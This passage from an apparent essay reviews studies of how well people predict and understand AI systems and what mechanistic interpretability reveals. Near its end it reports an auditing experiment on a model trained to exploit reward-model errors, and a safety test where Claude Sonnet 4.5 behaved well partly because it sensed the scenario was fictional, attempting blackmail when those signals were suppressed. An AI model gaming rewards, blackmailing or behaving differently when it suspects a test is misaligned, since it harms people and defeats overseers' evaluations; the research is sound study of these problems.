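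Other experiments suggest that people often reason this way. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to struggle with the questions that people find hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They also overestimated the systems' performance relative to their own.

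### Judging an answer already given

Users often want to know whether to believe an answer a system has given them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Each person read 40 answers. In the first experiment, every answer came with the explanation the model gave by default.

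Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates of how often models were right with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible outputs. Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were right considerably more often than they were, while the models' confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. The researchers call this difference between the accuracy of people's estimates and that of the models' confidence the calibration gap.

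They also found a discrimination gap, where discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer received the higher confidence. Guessing would achieve this in about 50 pairs out of 100.

| Model | Pairs in 100 ranked correctly by the model's confidence | Pairs in 100 ranked correctly by participants |
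|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 59 |
| PaLM2 | 75 | 60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 78 | 59 |

The models' outputs therefore depended on information about their own reliability that hardly reached the people reading the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54% of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

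People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting, after the experiment, the judgements where the wording happened to match, so they did not test a chatbot that adjusts its wording as it answers. Participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly under matched wording, because a person who realises that an answer is doubtful may still not know a better one.

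The researchers deliberately chose hard questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Participants also mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so a user asking about her own field would probably notice more of the errors.

A user could also ask the model in advance how likely it is to complete a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this with models from three companies on 1,140 programming tasks. All the models overestimated how many tasks they would solve, though most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. Such an estimate may help a user choose between two tasks, but the percentage itself is not reliable.

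### The illusion of explanatory depth

Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments with judges and algorithms relied on the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the original research by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt sure they knew how bicycles and zippers worked until they tried to explain them in detail.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people given explanations of an AI system. The explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the inputs. For a loan applicant, such an explanation might start from an average score of 50, add 20 for income and subtract 15 for debts, to give 55. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 online, none of them technical users. Participants tried to work out how the system behaved in general from explanations of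 single cases, and they felt they understood it less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

The loan example suggests why this might happen. The explanation is complete for one applicant, since the points add up to the model's output. But the model may give the same income only 5 points for another applicant who has no debts, so a user who concluded from the first case that this income is worth 20 points will predict the second case incorrectly.

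Studies that only ask people how well they understand a system cannot show whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw visual explanations of an AI system's decisions, with and without an added explanation by a language model. The added text moderately raised their ratings of understanding and trust. The ratings would have risen whether the text had informed people or only reassured them.

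In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured both users' confidence and their accuracy. The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted how it would answer a follow-up question. They then predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

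The kind of follow-up question mattered much more than the explanation did.

| Change from first question to follow-up | Example of a follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantity | "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Similar word | A sports car in place of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Added facts | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
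| New question written by a language model (average of three models) | | 53% | 53% |
| Changed assumption | A question about a French king visiting Berlin becomes one about a president, supposing that France has no king | 36% | 40% |

On questions with a changed assumption, participants' predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Some wrote that the explanation did not cover the changed condition. Explanations worked best when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, such as which pupils qualify for free school lunches. They could also mislead, as when one participant read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and thought it settled how GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

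Mayne and colleagues had found larger benefits from explanations, but their observers were language models. Hong and Roth's results suggest that models are poor substitutes for human observers. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of their weaker model observer by about 30 percentage points and that of their stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a model observer's prediction matched the person's only about 60 per cent of the time.

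People can also misread a longer account of a model's reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), researchers asked participants which of four earlier steps in a model's written reasoning had affected a later step. The researchers determined the answer by removing steps and checking whether the later one changed. Participants misjudged which steps had an effect, even though the researchers offered bonuses for high scores and included no trick options.

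### Teaching people where a model fails

Users might benefit more from a list of the subjects in which a model often goes wrong than from explanations of single answers. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set two conditions for including a subject on such a list. The subject should account for a good share of the model's errors, and the ratio of wrong to right answers within it should be at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in every three. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 60 questions about geometry. Geometry then accounts for 30 per cent of the errors, and its ratio of wrong to right answers is 1.

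In one study, 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of a set of multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail. People without a postgraduate background in computer science improved the most.

The training also made some predictions worse. For questions on general facts, accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent, but for moral scenarios it fell from 64 to 12 per cent, and for machine learning from 50 to 8 per cent. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. The study was small, and its participants were doctoral students and their friends. No comparison group repeated the questions without training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. An earlier study had found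 that similar training did not help people answer more questions correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can rightly decide not to use a model and still be unable to answer the question alone.

Training of this kind may become harder as models improve, because their errors may have too little in common for users to learn a rule. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, the researchers found five skills that met their threshold for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6 per cent of its errors. For GPT-4o they found only one, accounting for 11.2 per cent. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns.

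People should also learn from experience with a system, provided they notice when it is wrong and change their minds. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people who think of a system as a social partner forgive its "missteps". They can then keep a mistaken view of its reliability despite evidence against it.

Wood and Rebera are more hopeful. They accept that users cannot predict opaque systems as reliably as transparent ones, but argue that people with well-trained practical judgement can still use them responsibly. In one of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person in charge looks at the video and sees that he has no weapon. She did not need to predict the system, because she could check its output against the video. Wood and Rebera offer no data on how much such training helps.

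### Which predictions people get right

People predict a system best when it is a short formula they can see, or when a new question is nearly the same as one it has already answered. The evidence on formulas is strong, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the main result with new participants. The evidence on similar questions is weaker, because Hong and Roth's participants could often succeed by expecting the same answer again. That strategy can fail without warning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word could make language models more or less accurate on everyday problems. For example, models could complete a sentence about soup getting warmer but did poorly when the soup was on the table and getting colder. People also did poorly on that item, so a user's own difficulty might have warned her in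 this case.

Knowledge of the subject can also help users predict when a system will succeed, even if they don't know how it works. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and had human experts rate how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate where the experts gave higher ratings, but the models' own stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

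People are bad at predicting how a changed assumption will affect an answer, whether success in one subject carries over to another, and which of several fluent answers is wrong. This may be partly because they misunderstand how the system works. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which users commonly expected an assistant built on a language model to follow fixed rules, like a decision tree or a database search. It also cites evidence that players who judged an AI partner's abilities more accurately won more games. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that even users who have a good idea of a model's average quality may not know where it is weak. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

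Most of these results come from sessions of about an hour or less and from models that companies have since replaced. Even Hong and Roth's 2026 study used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which makes them easier to predict in one sense. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, a user who always expects a correct answer will predict its success equally often, but she will miss all its errors.

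## What specialists learn by looking inside

A user can judge a system only by its answers, but some specialists can also look inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct a trained network's computation from its weights and activity. So far they have nearly complete accounts of a few small networks and scattered findings about large ones.

### Adding on a clock

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so on a clock 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, then worked out how it solved the rest.

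The network adds numbers by treating them as angles, much as GPT-J seems to. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score:

cos(30° × (9 + 5 − *c*))

The score is 1 when *c* is 2 and only slightly lower, at 0.87, when *c* is 1 or 3. Adding another hand that moves 150 degrees an hour widens the gap.

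| Candidate answer | Score from the 30° hand | Score from the 150° hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Adding a second hand increases the correct answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. Extra hands matter even more on the 113-hour clock, because on its slowest hand the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998. The trained network used five hands, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns while the numbers run once around the clock.

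Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing layer, 433 each closely followed a formula based on a single hand. Replacing the activity of all 433 with the values from the formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five hands from the network's output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five hands cut the loss by 70 per cent, so what they removed was mostly noise.

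These tests are much more demanding than finding a pattern that looks like a clock, because a network running on wrong formulas should have given wrong answers. The account is still an approximation, since 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, but it comes closer than any other in this field to the eight-row table for the adder.

Looking inside also explained a puzzle about training. The network soon got all its practice sums right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 rounds of training, when its accuracy rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only its five hands and found that the clock had been forming gradually since about round 1,400. Someone who tested only the answers would have seen no progress for thousands of rounds.

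The researchers acknowledge that the work took a lot of manual effort on a small network with one task. Park (2026) points out in *Automation Without Understanding* that they could decode the network only because they recognised a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical way of breaking a pattern into waves. His essay argues for more funding for mathematics, so he has a reason to stress this, but a later result supports him.

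Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock, and researchers who looked for waves in these networks found nearly every frequency at once, with no obvious order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the disorder came from using the wrong transform. On a seven-hour clock, for example, one can write each number from 1 to 6 as a power of 3:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5

To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7, one can write both as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 7 counts as 1, and the answer is 3¹ = 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. The network's weights had been opaque to specialists who analysed them with the numbers in the usual order. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, a few clear frequencies appeared, showing that the network multiplied by adding exponents that wrap around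 like hours on a clock.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks add on a clock using a different method, which they called "pizza", and that others run more than one method in parallel.

The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. Halfway between 9 and 5 is 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. 8 + 6 has the same halfway point and answer. But 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the dial, so their halfway point is the centre, which has no direction. A network using this method needs another hand, moving at a different speed, to add such pairs. A network that adds angles can add these pairs as easily as any others, so a specialist can look for this difference even when both networks answer every sum correctly.

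*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits for the same sums. It argues that these circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. Both descriptions can be accurate, because different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, just as two calculators with different wiring can both add column by column.

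A single network may have several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activity is their sum. The unit computes OR if a specialist counts any activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if she sets the limit at 1.5. In a 2025 study, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logic operations such as XOR and searched them for every explanation that met the usual standards. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and more than one interpretation of the same circuit.

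This matters more to someone who wants to repair or change the network than to someone who only wants to predict its outputs. The explanations all agree about the outputs, but two of them may disagree about what a change will do. Making the change can then rule one out. But in a large model, specialists can test only a few of the possible changes, and they may never have thought of the rival explanation.

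### Tracing one answer through a large model

Nobody has written out formulas for most of the neurons in a large language model. The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 have a smaller aim, which is to explain one answer to one prompt. This is the method behind the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. As Lindsey and colleagues describe it, a specialist:

1. builds a replacement model out of features, and adds correction terms wherever it differs from the original
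2. calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, and drops the weak influences
3. labels the remaining features by reading the pieces of text that activate them, and groups those with similar meanings
4. suppresses or activates some of these features in the original model, to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained both a shortcut and the two-step route. In the latter, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

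The researchers then tested the two-step route. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They also found the features for California by tracing a prompt about Oakland, and swapped them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

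The swap is better evidence than the suppression. Damage to almost any part of a system might stop it from answering "Austin", but few changes would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had chosen. The swap shows that, for this prompt, the model's answer depended on an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The graphs leave a lot out. Specialists cannot interpret the correction terms. The method also doesn't break down the model's attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, so a graph can show that "Dallas" affected the answer without explaining why the model drew on that word. Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the quarter or so of prompts that gave them satisfying insight, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

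They are also slow to read. When the method works, a trained specialist usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but checking it can take longer. Anthropic says that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours, whereas current models' chains of thought run to thousands of words. In their 2026 review of this kind of research, Keller and Eisenmann judge that it is still far from explaining everything language models do.

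### Words the model has not written

A newer method gives faster but rougher results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns a pattern of activity inside a model into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. To build it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues calculate how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. They average the results over 1,000 pieces of text so that no single context decides them.

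In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The copied text contained no numbers. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed the intermediate result, "nine", in the model's middle layers and the answer, "seven", in later ones.

Changing these patterns can change what the model does next. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a question whose answer depended on how many legs a spider has. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

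In a larger test, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the activity that represents each concept into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping this part for another concept's put that other concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder with a change of the same size.

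Part of this result follows from the lens's design, which selects patterns by their effect on the model's output. The spider question is more informative, since the model had to use the concept to get the number of legs. The lens also misses a lot, because it works only for concepts that match a single word or fragment in the vocabulary, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model's layers.

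The lens also misses routine processing. According to Anthropic, when the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens detects, the model still interacted normally but lost more complex abilities such as reasoning in several steps. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache with colleagues, discusses another case. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains, which helps them predict where it will break, but the count does not show up in the lens unless the task asks for it.

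Anthropic invited that commentary. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and got similar results. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations that specialists can test. He also expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if it did not help in a particular investigation.

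Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of their findings with a theory of consciousness has drawn criticism. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the method unfalsifiable as a way of tracking consciousness and objects that the paper will probably never be peer reviewed. The lack of peer review is a fair complaint, although Nanda's replication partly makes up for it. The objection about consciousness does not affect the narrower finding that changing the pattern for "spider" changes the number of legs the model gives.

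### Testing the methods on a known machine

Specialists usually cannot check whether an explanation of a large model is correct, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying the methods of brain research to a machine that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the processor's behaviours.

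One of their tests copied studies of brain damage. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that any program can use.

The calculator's adder can lead to the same mistake. In 36 + 59, only the sixth column produces a carry. If the gate that produces that carry always gives 0, the calculator answers 31 instead of 95. It still gets 36 + 27 right, because no column in that sum carries. Someone who tried only these two sums might conclude that the gate is for adding 59.

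Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and for patterns that many transistors shared. They found plenty of both, but these findings did not explain how the processor works. Since their methods failed on a processor that can be understood, a similar failure with a brain or a neural network is poor evidence that it cannot be understood.

Interpretability researchers can make the same kind of mistake with features. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph normally responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has nothing to do with finding the state capital. But interpretability experiments are often better than disabling one part at a time. When researchers swapped Texas for California, they could predict a particular new answer, whereas Jonas and Kording could see only whether a game still started.

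A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested whether specialists could discover a language model's hidden goal. One group trained the model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training. For example, the program supposedly preferred recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four other teams, who did not know about this goal, then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, as a user would, did not. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success doesn't show how much they learned from the network itself.

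### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Most of this research tries to describe what a network does, but in a 2025 paper Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people what one had learned. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human player, so it might have learned ideas that people had not.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it preferred from worse ones. They discarded any pattern that did not help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, since an idea that cannot be taught to another network is unlikely to help a person. They also discarded patterns that human games could account for. For each remaining pattern, they collected positions in which it was especially strong.

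Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. The researchers did not describe the ideas to them in words. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the start, though some improved much more than others.

Only four players took part, and each saw only a few dozen positions. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. If a player tried 12 positions in the last round, for instance, two more correct moves would raise the score by 17 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. The result suggests that such teaching is possible.

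The study with grandmasters also shows that people can learn from a network without following its computation. The grandmasters never saw the network's weights, but they seem to have become better at anticipating its moves. They could do this because they already knew nearly everything else about the positions. A beginner shown the same moves would probably not have seen what the moves had in common.

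### What reaches an ordinary user

Some of these tools are open to anyone. Beckmann and Queloz direct readers to Neuronpedia, a website where people can strengthen or weaken a model's features and see how its answers change. In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge so much that the model steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge. Users can learn from these demonstrations that features exist and affect the output, but not which features produced a particular answer they received. For that they would need the skill to read the graphs, as well as access to the model's weights or internal activity, which companies rarely provide for their most capable models. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use by themselves, so they built an interactive display, but they warn that it too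 takes some time to master.

General lessons are easier to pass on to users than explanations of single answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features, active by default, that make it decline to answer. Features for familiar names suppress these default features. The model therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. It can also make up an answer without any interference if it recognises a name but has little other information about the person.

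A user who doesn't know what a feature is could still turn this into a rule of thumb and be more careful with answers about people who are only slightly famous. But the finding comes from one model released in 2024, and the researchers did not test whether the rule would help users spot false answers.

Users may benefit most from what specialists tell developers. In one safety test, a model reads a company's emails and has a chance to blackmail a supervisor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, but The Decoder reports that the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to these words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour depended partly on signs that the situation was not real, so the test made it look safer than it was. A user who read only the model's replies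 would have had no reason to suspect this.

A user has to take the specialists' word for such findings, and many of them work for the company that sells the model. A report that finds no problems is also weak evidence that there are none, much as a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a significant chance that their own method would miss important problems.

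## Whether complex systems must remain beyond understanding

Specialists can account for only fragments of what a large language model does. Better methods might fill in the rest, or some systems might be too complex for anyone ever to understand. Humphreys's definition of essential opacity makes room for such systems, but a definition cannot show that any exist. One argument that they do exist runs as follows:

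1. A person understands how a system works only if she can survey an accurate description of it, which means reading the whole description and checking how its parts fit together.
2. For some capable systems, every accurate description is too long for any person to survey.
3. Therefore nobody can understand how those systems work.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the argument requires every accurate description of the system to be too long. A list of GPT-J's six billion weights is one such description, and a person reading one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about 190 years to finish it. A complex system can also have a short accurate description. The game with fifty counters can be played in more than 20 billion ways, yet one sentence about multiples of three is enough to explain how to win.

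### Accurate explanations and comprehensible ones

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) defends a version of this argument. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could fully understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He claims that advanced AI systems will make some decisions of each kind, because more accurate explanations are harder to comprehend.

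His example is a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would make the explanation easy to follow, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them.

This dilemma assumes that an accurate explanation has to reproduce the calculation. Suppose the network would approve anyone with this applicant's income and deposit, whatever the other 98 facts were. Then "your income and deposit were enough" is accurate and easy to understand, though it leaves out most of the calculation. Not every decision has such a short reason. If the network approves everyone with at least 51 favourable facts out of the hundred, and no one else, then no set of fewer than 51 facts guarantees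 approval, but the rule itself fits into one sentence.

Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can give every three-bit string its own shorter code. The same is true at any length. One can write any system and its input as a long string of bits, and some strings of that length will have no shorter exact description.

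The compression argument proves that some possible systems have no short exact description, but not that any useful system is among them. Training gives a network regularities that random bits lack, and researchers often compress trained networks considerably. Mathematicians have proved that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string, so a long search that fails to find a short description does not prove that none exists. For example, networks that multiply in modular (clock) arithmetic looked disordered until researchers put the numbers in a different order.

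Another of Yampolskiy's reasons is that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. But people do not have to keep everything in their heads. A pupil with pencil and paper can add two 100-digit numbers one column at a time. Limited memory is a more serious obstacle when a person cannot study the parts of a system separately.

Yampolskiy grants that people can understand simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, and compares the explanations it would give us to what adults tell small children about where babies come from. His worry has some basis, since nobody can follow existing chess endgame tables or 200-terabyte proofs in full. But these results may have short explanations that nobody has found.

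### Descriptions that leave things out

A litre of air contains about 25 thousand billion billion molecules, and nobody could track them all. Yet a student can understand why squeezing the air into half the space doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. The molecules are closer together, so they hit each part of the walls twice as often. The simplest gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, a deliberate simplification that philosophers call an idealisation.

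People understand gases through idealised models that are not completely accurate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, report that philosophers disagree about what idealisations are but agree that their value does not depend on accuracy alone. A good idealisation helps people notice something about its subject that would otherwise be hard to find. The first premise is therefore too strict, unless "accurate" means accurate enough for some purpose.

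Idealisations can also mislead. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that a person can trust a simplified model only if she knows where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Engineers know that the simplest gas law fails at high pressure, and they have corrections for it. Users have no comparable guide to language models. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths is a helpful simplification for 36 + 59, but no one can use it to predict which longer sums the model will get wrong.

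In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that anything like the gas law exists for the more complicated things brains do. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their earlier collisions, so a few averages are enough to describe a gas. But each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events from the animal's whole life. Trained networks seem more like brains than gases in this respect, because their weights store what they learned from the data.

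### Knowing how a network came about

Lillicrap and Kording see the main obstacle as the fact that some skills are hard to compress. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, with little success. Lillicrap and Kording think any short list of rules for Go would leave out a great deal, because a long tail of further rules would still improve a player's game.

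Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of systems that recognise everyday objects. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. A system that matches human knowledge has to store a huge number of such facts. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

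They therefore propose understanding a network through three things its developers choose: its architecture (how its units connect), its objective (the loss that training reduces) and its learning rule. These fit into a few pages of code, which students can learn. Someone who knows them can build variants of the network and adapt it to new tasks, which a list of weights alone would not allow.

Researchers can also use this knowledge to predict how a finished system will behave. McCoy and colleagues, for example, worked out from the training objective alone that language models would perform poorly when the correct answer was improbable.

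However, the recipe does not explain particular outputs. Lillicrap and Kording admit they cannot say how a trained network classifies one image as a cat and another as a dog. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) points out that a true account of a system's general design and purpose is not enough to explain a specific decision or to make people trust the system. It adds that nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses such a system to become a computer scientist. If Stein and Raidl are right that training is also opaque, a person may know the learning rule and still be unable to follow what it did during training.

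Some networks can be described briefly. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify its state. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) discusses a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, which requires matching the points that show the same spot. By tracing its weights, the researchers found that the network worked mainly by suppressing wrong matches instead of detecting right ones, a strategy nobody had programmed into it.

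These networks were simple or had one narrow task. Even if a language model as a whole has no short description, some of its parts might. A specialist could then understand how the model recalls state capitals without understanding how it writes jokes. The argument from length does not rule this out, because it depends on the assumption that understanding a system is all or nothing.

### Using a simpler model instead

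Even if nobody can understand complex models, people may not need them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns tables of data whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income. She writes that when developers prepare such data well, simple models often predict about as accurately as complex ones.

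One of her examples is COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis as likely to reoffend. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1 per cent of entries contain a typing error, independently of one another, the probability that all 130 are correct is

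0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27

so nearly three forms in four contain at least one error.

Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the problems they noticed in the data, and their most accurate models were simple.

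These examples come from Rudin's own fields, including criminal justice and energy, so they do not show how often simple models do as well as complex ones. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux found that models made of many decision trees generally did better than neural networks on medium-sized tables of data. This supports Rudin's view that such data seldom require a neural network, but a person cannot easily read a model made of hundreds of trees either.

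Simple models work well on tables because someone has already chosen meaningful columns. A pixel means nothing on its own, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a system for images or text has to construct its own useful features. Networks need many weights to do this.

Rudin thinks developers can make image systems more interpretable without losing accuracy. With Chaofan Chen and others, she built one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of the photographs the system was trained on. A user can see that the system matched a wing with a similar wing. However, a neural network calculates the similarity, so the user cannot see why the system counts the two wings as alike.

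Nobody has built a readable model of language that comes close to a large language model. Rudin's evidence therefore weakens the argument from length most for decisions about bail and loans, where people often badly want explanations, and barely weakens it for chatbots.

### How hard it is to explain one decision

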